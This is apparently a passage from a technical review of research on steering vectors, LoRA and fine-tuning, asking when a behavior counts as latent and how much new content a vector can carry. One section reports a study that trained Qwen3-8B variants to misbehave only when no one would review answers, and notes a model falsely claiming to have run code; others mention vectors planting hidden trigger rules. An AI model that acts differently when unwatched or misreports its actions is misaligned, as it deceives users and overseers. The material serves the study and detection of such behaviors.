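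The explanation is incomplete, because in Qwen 2.5 7B neither adding nor removing the student vector accounted for the whole effect. The explanation is also mostly limited to LoRA, since full fine-tuning didn't transfer the preferences in any of the three models Blank and colleagues tested. The effect also depended on optimizers such as Adam, which scale the update for each parameter separately.

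### Vectors trained for mathematics

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) gave an early sign that a vector could bring out arithmetic. Mack and Turner trained vectors of a fixed length to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, without specifying any behavior. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made the small base model Qwen-1.8B write out its reasoning, and accuracy on other problems of the same type rose from 11% to 63%. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, so someone has to pick out the useful ones. But the vector can't have stored the answers, because training never used them.

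In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training made the ones with a correct final answer more likely. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
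|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The very large gains for the two general base models are probably inflated by how answers were scored. An answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command, and base models often don't follow such instructions, so their initial scores near 1% probably understate their ability. The chat model's rise from 66% to 87% is more informative. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the reasoning skills already existed, but they base this partly on the assumption that a vector can only amplify features the model already has, which is the claim at issue.

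*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for image and video generators. Fitted steering vectors approximated the effect of reinforcement learning, and a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over them. The vectors raised the base model's score on PickScore, an automatic measure of image quality, by 1.4 points, while random vectors of equal length lowered it by 4.7.

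Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested whether mathematical reasoning needs a vector at every layer. They trained a vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of these vectors improved accuracy on six math benchmarks. None matched a full set of vectors when the models sampled their answers at random, but several did when the models always chose the most probable token. A single vector at one layer can therefore recover much of the benefit of training, though not always all of it.

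In the Qwen model, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. Like the "banana" vector, it can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt instead raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. One short word can't teach mathematics, so the model already had that part of the ability, and an ordinary prompt could elicit it without access to the activations.

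The first token may matter for other behaviors too. Across six tests with longer answers, Gröger and colleagues found that a LoRA kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model read the prompt and chose its first token, and 12% when it was active only for the rest of the answer.

Sinii and colleagues also moved full sets of vectors between related models. Vectors trained on a base model gave its chat version 55 to 94% of the gain that the chat version got from its own vectors. Much of what these vectors act on must therefore exist before chat training and remain after it. Vectors trained on the chat versions gave the base models only 28 to 38% of the gain that the base models got from their own, so the chat versions' vectors may depend partly on something that chat training added.

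## The cost of steering compared with the cost of fine-tuning

Constant vectors match LoRA on many tasks with far fewer trained parameters. Steering takes up much less storage than fine-tuning, but it needs about as many examples and can be harder to tune. People often take the small number of parameters as a sign that the model already had the behavior, but that argument depends on whether we compare the methods by size, examples needed, or difficulty of tuning.

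### Five costs for one model

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, and each activation vector has 1,536 numbers. At two bytes (16 bits) per number, one steering vector takes up 3 kB. A shift adapter has 28 such vectors, or 43,008 numbers, and takes up 86 kB. A rank-8 LoRA on every weight matrix in those layers has about 9.2 million numbers and takes up 18 MB. Full fine-tuning changes about 1.5 billion numbers, or 3 GB.

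The table lists these sizes alongside four other measures. The results on examples, learning rates and relevance come from Gröger and colleagues. In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a judge model rated relevance, meaning how well the answers still fit the request, from 0 to 2. This rating is a proxy here for damage to other abilities.

| Cost | One extracted vector | Shift adapter | Rank-8 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
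|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers changed | 1,536 (3 kB) | 43,008 (86 kB) | 9.2 million (18 MB) | 1.5 billion (3 GB) |
| Information to supply | Prompts, recipe, choice of candidate | The numbers, or the training examples | The numbers, or the training examples | The numbers, or the training examples |
| Examples | Tens to hundreds of contrasting examples | 8 give 59% of the gain from 80 | 8 give 71% of the gain from 80 | No comparable result |
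| Computation and search | Model runs, then a search over layers and strengths | Gradient descent, with learning rates over a 1,000-fold range | Gradient descent, with learning rates over a 50-fold range | Gradient descent on every weight |
| Relevance of answers | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.58 | No comparable result |

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to what a method can achieve. When Gröger and colleagues raised the rank of their LoRAs from 1 to 64, the number of trained parameters for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 1.2 million to 74 million, but average accuracy across all models and tasks changed by only 0.003.

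A vector also needs less precision than 16 bits per number. Gröger and colleagues rotated trained vectors away from their learned direction and found that the vectors typically kept at least 90% of their effect up to an angle of 34°, and half up to 50°. If a vector's entries follow a normal distribution, keeping only their signs rotates it by about 37°. One bit per number would then preserve most of the effect, and the shift adapter would shrink from 86 kB to about 5 kB. This is a rough estimate, since a vector with a few very large entries would lose more of its effect.

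### Why an extracted vector costs fewer bits than its length suggests

A file's size is only an upper limit on the information in it. A million digits of pi fill a million bytes, but a short program can print them all. Anyone who has the model can likewise recompute an extracted vector, so a full description of the vector needs only the prompts, the extraction method (such as a difference of means) and which candidate vector was chosen.

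That choice takes very little information. A model with 80 layers and five token positions gives 400 candidates, so picking one takes log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits. Picking one of nine strengths adds 3.2 bits. Donoway and colleagues use the same formula for a learner identifying which of m equally likely rules is correct, which takes log₂ m bits however complicated the rules are.

The prompts take more bits to encode. A language model can compress text by giving shorter codes to more probable tokens, with −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. If a researcher uses 256 instructions of 15 tokens each, at an average of 4 bits per token, the instructions take 15,360 bits, or 1.9 kB, which is not much less than the 3 kB vector.

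The saving is much larger when the researcher extracts a vector at every layer, because the same prompts produce all of them. The description stays at about 1.9 kB, while the vectors take up 86 kB. Using fewer prompts also increases the saving. Activation Addition, an early steering method, subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another. At 12 tokens each, the two prompts would take about 100 bits.

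A trained vector does not automatically have such a short description. Recomputing it requires the training examples with their answers, and if the answers came from outside the model, the description has to include them. But Gröger and colleagues trained their French and persona vectors on answers that the same model had written under a system prompt. The model could write those answers again from the system prompt and the questions, so these vectors also have descriptions much shorter than 86 kB.

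If a vector described by a few hundred bits containing no answers makes a model answer many different questions correctly, the answers must come from the model. The short description matters only when the vector works, since a single seed number is enough to specify a random vector.

### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* applies the same reasoning to whole tasks. Write C(T, δ) for the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on a task T with no model to use, and C(T, δ | θ) for the length when it can use a model with weights θ. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

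I = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

This subtraction gives the right result for the "banana" vector. A program that always prints "banana" takes a few bytes with or without a language model, so the difference is about zero and the model contributes nothing. Solving school math problems without a model would presumably take a very long program, so if a short program can solve them using a model, the model supplies most of what is needed.

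No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers searched for short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length. A program's length included its Python script and any data or weights in it, but not the standard software libraries it used. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples that they unpacked and trained the model on, and others contained the weights of a trained LoRA. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among the medium ones, and LoRA weights among the longest.

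The researchers tested three models that had completed only the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. A program about 280 times as long, at 151 kB, brought it to 78.4%, and longer programs hardly improved on that. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

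The researchers did not test steering vectors. But 545 bytes is less than a fifth of the size of a single uncompressed vector for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a vector isn't necessarily the most compact way to elicit a behavior.

The best program the researchers found for Olmo3 7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K when the model's weights were randomly initialized, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Short programs therefore work because of what the model learned in pretraining. Post-training then makes the same ability reachable with a much shorter program. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3 3B reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 GB, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kB made little further difference.

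This drop doesn't show that post-training only brought out knowledge the model already had, because SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-training data included GSM8K's training examples, so part of the change may come from practice on this kind of problem. The 6.2 GB figure is only an upper limit, and someone may find a shorter program for the pretrained model.

### Excess description length

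Task complexity measures a finished program. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much usable information a model absorbs during training, which they call excess description length, or EDL. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits the model needs to encode the correct answer. After training, they measure the average loss on new examples. With n training examples,

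EDL = sum of the recorded losses − n × final loss on new examples

They explain the formula with an example in which Alice and Bob start with identical models. Alice has the training answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob each answer in compressed form, and both train on it before she sends the next, so their models stay identical. The sum of the losses is the length of her whole message. The subtracted part is the length of the message she would need to send the same number of new answers using the finished model. The difference is what the model learned from the original message that also helps with new examples.

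Memorization adds almost nothing to the EDL. If the training answers are random, a model may memorize them all, but its loss on new examples doesn't fall, so the EDL stays close to zero. The measure therefore includes a test on held-out inputs.

A simplified case shows how elicitation and teaching differ. Suppose a model needs 4 bits per answer before it can do a task and 0.5 bits afterward. In the elicitation case, the model can do the task after training on one example. In the teaching case, its predictions don't improve until it has trained on 100 examples.

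| Training examples | Elicitation, total EDL | Elicitation, per example | Teaching, total EDL | Teaching, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 bits | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3.5 bits | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 bits | 0.035 | 350 bits | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 bits | 0.0035 | 350 bits | 0.35 |

After 100 examples the two models perform equally well, so we can't tell from their final scores which one had the ability beforehand, but we can tell from the EDL. When fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, the total EDL is small relative to the improvement, and the amount per example falls from the start. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, the total is large, and the amount per example can rise before it falls.

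Real tasks are less clear-cut because models also have to learn the answer format. They learn it quickly, which can produce an early burst of EDL even when the model lacks the ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. The same precaution would help when testing trained vectors on short-answer tasks, where part of the gain comes from format.

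*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. In many cases, a few bits from a single example gave models a large share of their maximum performance. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. When Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill that the task depended on, such as multiplication, training on the task went from looking like teaching to looking like elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a correlation because they knew which model had the skill.

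Donoway and colleagues also use EDL to give a rough limit on what small adapters can do. They report that adapters such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning when they have to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, or more than about 1 bit per trained parameter in teaching. If the same limits held for a shift adapter with 43,008 parameters, it would start to fall behind at roughly 430 to 4,300 bits in elicitation and 43,000 bits in teaching. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the per-parameter limits.

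### Interventions with fewer numbers than a vector

Some changes to the weights train fewer values than a steering vector does, so they are better evidence that a behavior is latent if a small number of trained values counts as evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

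At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes. Their positions add almost nothing because one random seed can specify them all. A single steering vector for Qwen2.5-1.5B has 15 times as many numbers, so it isn't the smallest intervention. But the 100 parameters give at most half the gain, and some of that may come from answer format.

The constant-vector argument doesn't apply to these weight changes, because their effect varies with the input. The evidence comes entirely from the small amount of information in the changes.

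### Examples, computation and search

Steering doesn't clearly need fewer examples than fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters and rank-8 LoRAs on small sets of examples in four models and tested them on 200 new examples. For French, bullet points and two personas, shift adapters trained on 8 examples achieved 59% of the gain they achieved with 80 examples, compared with 71% for LoRAs. For simple rules such as repeating the input, the figures were 68% for shift adapters and 66% for LoRAs. With 32 examples, shift adapters achieved 83% of their 80-example gain for French, bullet points and personas, and 92% for the simple rules.

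The models varied widely around the average. With 8 examples of the first group of behaviors, the shift adapter kept 72% of its gain in Gemma 2 2B but only 30% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

To test what the vectors learn from so few examples, the researchers trained three shift adapters for the same behavior on separate sets of 8 examples and averaged them. On French, bullet points and the personas, the averaged adapter kept 59% of the full gain, compared with 47% for a single adapter in the same test. If each adapter had mainly stored its own examples, averaging should have weakened the effect. The improvement suggests that the three adapters shared a useful direction and that averaging removed some of what was particular to each set.

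Extracting a steering vector doesn't require gradients, but searching for the right layer and strength can take more compute than the extraction. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used 900 pairs of contrasting answers to extract a sycophancy vector at every layer, which takes 1,800 runs of the model. Raj then tried two strengths at every layer, followed by eight strengths at each of nine layers. For a 32-layer model with 300 validation questions per setting, this search takes up to 40,800 runs. Checking for damage to other abilities took tens of thousands more.

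Training a vector takes about as much computation per step as training a LoRA, since gradients have to pass back through the later layers in both cases. Full fine-tuning also computes a gradient for every weight, so each step takes roughly one and a half times as much computation. But vectors can be harder to tune. Gröger and colleagues found that the best learning rate varied across models and tasks by a factor of up to 1,000 for shift adapters, compared with 50 for rank-8 LoRAs. Those factors cover the full range of rates they tried, so the true ranges may be wider.

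### Behavior gained and abilities lost

The damage from steering depends on how strong the steering is, and Raj measured how far a vector can change a behavior before the damage becomes unacceptable. Raj tested seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering each behavior up and down in each model gave 56 cases.

For each case, Raj chose the layer with the largest effect on behavior. Raj then chose the most effective strength that kept the drop in score within a limit on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, which test general knowledge, science and common sense. Raj fixed these settings and measured both behavior and benchmark performance on new questions.

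| Allowed loss on each benchmark | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behavior on new questions, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Some of those failures may not reflect real damage, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit, and each benchmark had only 1,200 to 1,500 new questions. For example, a vector might correct as many answers as it spoiled, affecting 5% of 1,500 questions in total. Its average effect would be zero, but the lower end of the interval would be about −1.1 points, so the vector would fail.

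The behavioral effects were specific to the extracted directions. These vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors barely changed it, even when Raj scaled them to disrupt unrelated predictions as much as the extracted vectors did.

Tests that were not used to choose the strength showed more damage. With the settings for the 3-point limit, accuracy on the math test GSM8K fell by 10 points on average. Perplexity on ordinary text, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by 6.6%. The math test used just 64 problems, and the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of the 56 cases. Still, multiple-choice tests seem to miss damage that appears when a model has to write out several steps. The very small losses that Gröger and colleagues found with shift adapters on other tasks also come from short-answer tests, so they may understate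 the damage.

Success on multiple-choice questions didn't always carry over to written answers either. In written answers, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering toward refusal didn't increase refusal, and hallucination went up slightly whichever way Raj steered.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and the amount of damage varies by model. When Gröger and colleagues trained full weight matrices instead of low-rank ones, Mistral 7B's typical perplexity tripled, while that of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B stayed about the same.

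### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on AxBench

A fair comparison has to score both the behavior and any damage to the rest of the answer. The benchmark AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) does this for 500 concepts. A judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how much of the concept it contains, how relevant it is to the request, and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. In the original comparison, prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and difference-of-means vectors did much worse.

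Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B with trained vectors included. Shift adapters scored 0.867 and rank-8 LoRAs 0.914. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.180 when applied at one layer and 0.207 when applied at every layer. The researchers used different instructions and shorter answers than the original benchmark, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's prompting result.

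The difference-of-means vectors at every layer contain exactly as many numbers as the shift adapter but score less than a quarter as high. The gap in scores comes from how the researchers found the vectors, not from the size of the intervention.

The extracted vectors kept answers relevant largely because they had so little effect. At every layer, they scored above zero on only 132 of the 500 concepts, compared with 435 for the shift adapter. Doubling the steering strength cut the score from 0.207 to 0.017 as the text degenerated. An extracted vector may be simple to describe but reduce fluency too much before it brings out the behavior.

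### Thresholds and rankings

A definition of "latent" could set an upper limit, such as a 10 kB program or 100 examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* doesn't set one, on the grounds that there is no principled way to choose a program size and a target score.

A fixed limit on program length is hard to defend because the length depends on the language the program is written in. Switching languages adds at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a program of several gigabytes but could exceed the entire length of a 545-byte program. Verdicts based on a limit could also change over time, since a behavior that takes 1 MB today might take 1 kB once someone finds a better prompt.

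The results on randomly chosen parameters don't suggest a natural cutoff either, because the share of the gain recovered follows a smooth logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows. The hundredfold gap between elicitation and teaching in bits per trained number is a better candidate for a cutoff. But the gap depends on the training method, and models that know part of a skill would presumably fall within it.

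Rankings avoid much of this difficulty because the same conventions apply to everything being compared. The efficiency comparison between broad and narrow misalignment was one such ranking. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used rankings to detect hidden behaviors. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One version failed to mention obvious dangers in that situation, while its control always warned the user. Ten attempts to expose the behavior with altered prompts and prefilled answers failed to distinguish the five models from their controls.

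The researchers then fine-tuned each pair on 450 open examples of the behavior, updating only a random share of the parameters. At 5%, all five models with a hidden behavior generalized from these examples faster than their controls. With too few parameters, neither model in a pair learned anything, and with too many, the difference between them disappeared. Learning speed therefore helped identify a hidden behavior only when the researchers trained an intermediate share of the parameters and compared the model with a control.

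The most useful share also varied. It was 3 to 10% for most of the behaviors but 10 to 50% for laziness, which meant completing only part of a task. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations. In one experiment, it took 15 to 25% of the LoRA parameters to produce about as much expressed distress as all of them did. In another, 5% was enough, so a limit based on one experiment would be wrong for the other.

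The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any, and an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the LoRA parameters produced 64% of the full effect for the false claims about code and none of it for the other two behaviors.

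These rankings measure something close to latency, but not identical to it. Gemma needed at least 25% of the parameters to learn to answer English questions in Greek, more than it needed for distress in the same experiment. But Gemma can already write Greek, and changing the language of an answer is a typical use of steering, so answering in Greek could still count as latent under the steering definition. The number of parameters needed seems to depend on how readily a model already shows a behavior, and not only on whether it has the ability.

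## New content that a vector can carry into a model

A steering vector for Qwen2.5-1.5B takes only 3 kB, but that is enough to store hundreds of short facts. Training the vector on examples could put such facts into it, and steering would then produce a behavior that was never in the model. To check for these false positives, researchers need behaviors that a model can't have learned beforehand. Gröger and colleagues created some by making up arbitrary tables.

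### Lookup tables in a shift adapter

One task uses a table that assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet. The model has to answer with the word assigned to the input's first letter. Another task is a cipher that replaces the first letter according to a fixed substitution. Both assignments are arbitrary, so pretraining can't have taught them.

Shift adapters learned both tasks. Across 18 models, they answered 86% of new prompts correctly for the lookup table and 80% for the cipher. The best extracted vectors scored 4% on the lookup table and 43% on the cipher. This kind of cipher has few possible answers, so some of the vectors' 43% may come from repeating a common one.

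The lookup task meets the main conditions in the definition of latency. The test prompts are new, the correct answer depends on the input, and a random vector cannot supply the assigned words. The table would therefore count as latent under this definition, even though the model had never encountered it.

A toy example shows how one constant vector can give different answers for different inputs. Suppose the early layers turn three inputs into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the later layers output the dot product of each with the vector the researcher adds. Adding (7, 2, 9) produces the answers 7, 2 and 9, and adding (4, 8, 1) produces 4, 8 and 1. The constant-vector argument still holds, because the frozen model determines which answer goes with which input, but all the answers come from the vector.

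A shift adapter can hold around 200 table entries, and training it on far more reduces the number it answers correctly. With a table of 100 entries, it answered 99 correctly on average. The number rose to 205 with 250 entries and 216 with 300, then fell to 185 with 400 and 115 with 500. A rank-1 LoRA still answered 95% of a 500-entry table correctly.

### The lookup and the entries

The researchers also separated the ability to use a table from the entries in it. They trained 24 shift adapters on 24 different tables with the same 50 keys, then averaged them. If each adapter is the sum of a part common to all tables and a part specific to its own, averaging keeps the common part and mostly cancels the specific parts. If the specific parts are unrelated and equally long, their average is about a fifth (1/√24) as long as each one.

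The researchers added this shared part to the model and held it fixed while they trained another set of vectors, the stored part, on the entries of a new table. They then tested different combinations in 10 models.

| Added to the model | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Stored part alone | Ordinary text |
| Shared part alone | An invented entry (98% of answers) |
| Shared part and one table's stored part | An entry from that table (99%) |
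| Stored part, with a shared part estimated from 24 other tables | The correct entry (77%) |
| Stored part, with a shared part for looking up keys from values | Almost never the correct entry (0.0%) |

The shared part makes the model try to look up an entry even when there is no table, so the model invents an entry. Replacing the stored part changes the model's answers. The two parts separate more cleanly in the Llama models, where the shared part from 24 other tables retrieved at least 99% of entries, than in SmolLM2-1.7B, where it retrieved only 34%.

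The last row shows that the stored part works only with a lookup in the direction it was trained for. Changing the shared part by the same distance in a random direction left 76% of answers correct, so the size of the change doesn't explain the failure.

A shift adapter trained on a table elicits an ability to look things up, which the frozen model must largely supply, and also teaches the model the entries. The final score combines the two, so a high score doesn't show that the model already had everything needed for the behavior.

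### A whole text in one vector

Other researchers have stored far more than 200 entries in a single vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed one trainable vector at the start of a frozen model's input. They trained a separate vector for each text, using gradient descent to adjust it until the model predicted that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens.

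The model can predict much of a book passage from its knowledge of English, so the vector doesn't have to supply all of it. The model gets much less of that help with random words, but one vector could still make it reproduce a 792-token sequence of them. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by similar amounts for the two kinds of text, about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. That is around 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector, but far too much content to have been in the model by chance.

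These experiments counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens when given the correct preceding text at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) found that a model can meet this standard and still be unable to write the text by itself. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1% of tokens right when given the correct preceding text, but only 0.4% when it had to write the text by itself. The few errors were in the first two tokens, and they made nearly all of the text it wrote after them wrong too.

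When the text was lengthened one token at a time, with perfect reproduction required at each stage, Llama-3.1-8B could write an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector. This confirms that a single vector can carry a large amount of text.

The vectors also hurt the model's performance. Tarasov and colleagues placed each vector before the text it encoded and gave the model multiple-choice questions about how the text continues. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell from 62% to 41% (guessing would give 25%). On another benchmark, which required written answers, the models produced almost no usable answers, while a random vector in the same position did little harm. Vectors like these would fail the definition's requirement that the model keep its other abilities.

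Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the capacity reflects how easily a vector can steer a model through its attention, rather than a rich encoding of meaning that the model can use in other ways. To find where this steering happens, they blocked attention to the vector at different layers. Some later layers attended heavily to it, but blocking any one of them made little difference. Blocking the early layers stopped the model from reproducing the text and restored its accuracy on HellaSwag. The steering therefore happens mainly in the early layers, and the later layers' heavy attention to the vector is a side effect.

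### Why capacity depends on the model

The amount of text a vector can carry also depends on the frozen model that decodes it. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them to repair the damage. With a vector of the same length each time, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32.

They conclude that capacity grows with both depth and width. Their Qwen3 results support this, as the first eight layers of Qwen3-8B reproduced more text than all of Qwen3-4B (625 tokens against 512). But SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24, and it outperformed the larger SmolLM3-3B at every depth they compared. These models also differ in their training, so the effect of width is less certain than that of depth.

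Training seems to matter as well. Kuratov and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 512 tokens from one vector, while the older Pythia-1.4B could reproduce only 160.

Because a vector can carry new content into a model, the evidence that OLMo-2-7B learned most writing systems between two points in pretraining is harder to interpret. The later checkpoint may also have been better at using content stored in the vectors. Testing on new questions rules out the possibility that the vectors stored the answers, but they could still have carried fragments such as common words in each language.

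### How far the cramming results apply to steering

An input vector has its own position in the sequence, so each later token can attend to it and extract something different. A shift adapter instead adds the same vector to the activations for every token, which gives the model no separate position to attend to. Cramming is also an easier task, since each vector only has to produce a single text. Like the vector that always produces "banana", it doesn't have to produce correct answers to different prompts.

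The 1,438-token figure shows that a frozen model can recover a large amount of new content from a single vector inserted in a suitable place, but it is not an estimate of how much a steering vector can hold.

Gröger and colleagues ran a closer test by training shift adapters on documents and then asking the model questions about them. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the adapters achieved 56% of the improvement gained by putting the document in the prompt, and LoRAs achieved 61%. On CoQA, which uses conversations about a text, the figures were only 13% and 17%. Constant vectors can therefore carry some information from ordinary documents as well as from artificial tables, though much less reliably than the prompt.

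### Testing on keys the vector never saw

If a vector works by storing entries, it should fail on entries that its training didn't include. In their experiment with small training sets, Gröger and colleagues also trained each shift adapter on eight examples, which covered eight of the 26 keys in the table of letters and words.

The adapters answered 28% of prompts correctly when the first letter had appeared in training, and 0.1% when it hadn't. LoRAs trained on the same examples scored 48% and 0%, respectively. On the cipher, the adapters scored 69% on letters that had appeared in training and 0% on the rest. By contrast, eight examples were enough to give steered traits more than half of their full gain on new instructions.

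The adapters were bound to fail on unseen letters, because the words are arbitrary and nobody could work out the missing ones. The failure confirms that the adapters were storing entries, but it is little evidence about traits. The traits' transfer to new instructions is more useful evidence, because stored answers can't explain it.

Averaging three adapters trained on separate sets of examples also distinguishes the two cases. It improved the results for traits, but for the lookup table it reduced the share of the full gain from 10% to 7%, because adapters that store different entries mostly dilute each other.

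### When held-out inputs are not new enough

Success on new prompts does not always require the vector to carry new information. In the experiments on lists of invented words, one rule randomly assigned each first letter one of three answers. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on 10,000 lists and tested them on lists made entirely of new words. The adapters scored 100% in all four models. The new words began with the same letters as the training words, so the adapters needed only that rule. It takes at most 26 × log₂ 3, or about 41 bits, which a vector can easily hold.

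Gröger and colleagues nevertheless treat this rule as something the models already represented, because a linear probe could recover the correct answers from the original activations. But the activations contained the first letter, and the probe learned which answer goes with each letter from its labeled training examples. Its success therefore doesn't show that the models already represented the rule.

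Their rule based on the number of words has the same weakness. The correct answer was the remainder after dividing the number of words by three, but the lists had only 1 to 12 words, so a table with 12 entries would be enough. The adapters did at least as well, scoring 93 to 100%, on a version that assigned answers to the 12 lengths at random, so their success with remainders is not evidence that the model was doing division. Testing the adapters on lists of 13 or more words would help distinguish a rule from a table.

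The amount of training data can also change the result. In a separate experiment, shift adapters did no better on the remainder rule than always giving the most common answer. The researchers normally used 160 examples to train adapters on tables, so the larger training set of 10,000 lists may explain the later success.

A vector can also store a rule that works for any number of inputs. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a steering vector to give Qwen3.5-9B a hidden rule of answering in French when the prompt contains a woman's name. The model could presumably already recognize such names and write in French, but the arbitrary connection between them was new. Testing the vector on more names would show that the connection generalizes, but not whether the model had it beforehand. The same problem applies to the vector that linked an arbitrary trigger to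 risky choices.

### A vector that learned a random function

Dubiński and colleagues' main experiment used a function that no language model could have learned in pretraining. The function was a small neural network they created with 420 random parameters, which takes four whole numbers from −50 to 50 and returns four others. When they asked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to predict the outputs, only 3 of its 3,000 answers even had the right format.

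The researchers trained one steering vector on 48,000 examples of the function and added it at a single layer, to the last token of the prompt. They compared it with a student model that acquired the function through subliminal learning. A teacher model, fine-tuned on 50,000 examples, wrote lists of words and answers to unrelated instructions. The researchers filtered out digits and words related to the task, then trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

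The table gives the share of variation in the correct outputs that each method explained. Always predicting the average output scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. The linear formula is a weighted sum of the four inputs, fitted to the training examples.

| Test inputs | Linear formula | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
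| The same numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Whole numbers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

On new whole numbers, the vector did as well as the student and better than the linear formula. An ordinary test on held-out inputs would therefore count this partial skill as latent, although the function was random. The vector has 2,048 numbers, almost five times as many as the network it imitated, so it can hold a good deal of information about the function. But it captured only a modest part, and the frozen model must have supplied some general ability to process numbers.

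On the other inputs, the vector loses more of its score than the student or the teacher does. Adding 0.5 to each number reduced the vector's score to 28% of its original value, and the student's and the teacher's to 76%. These inputs are harder for all three, but what the vector learned depends much more on the exact form of the training data.

The comparison doesn't show that constant vectors always generalize badly. The researchers trained the vector directly on whole numbers and their outputs, while the student never saw the task and learned through a rank-32 LoRA in its attention layers. Either difference could explain the result. They also compared the vector with the student on only one of the three random networks, the one where subliminal learning worked best. On the other two, the student scored slightly below the linear formula.

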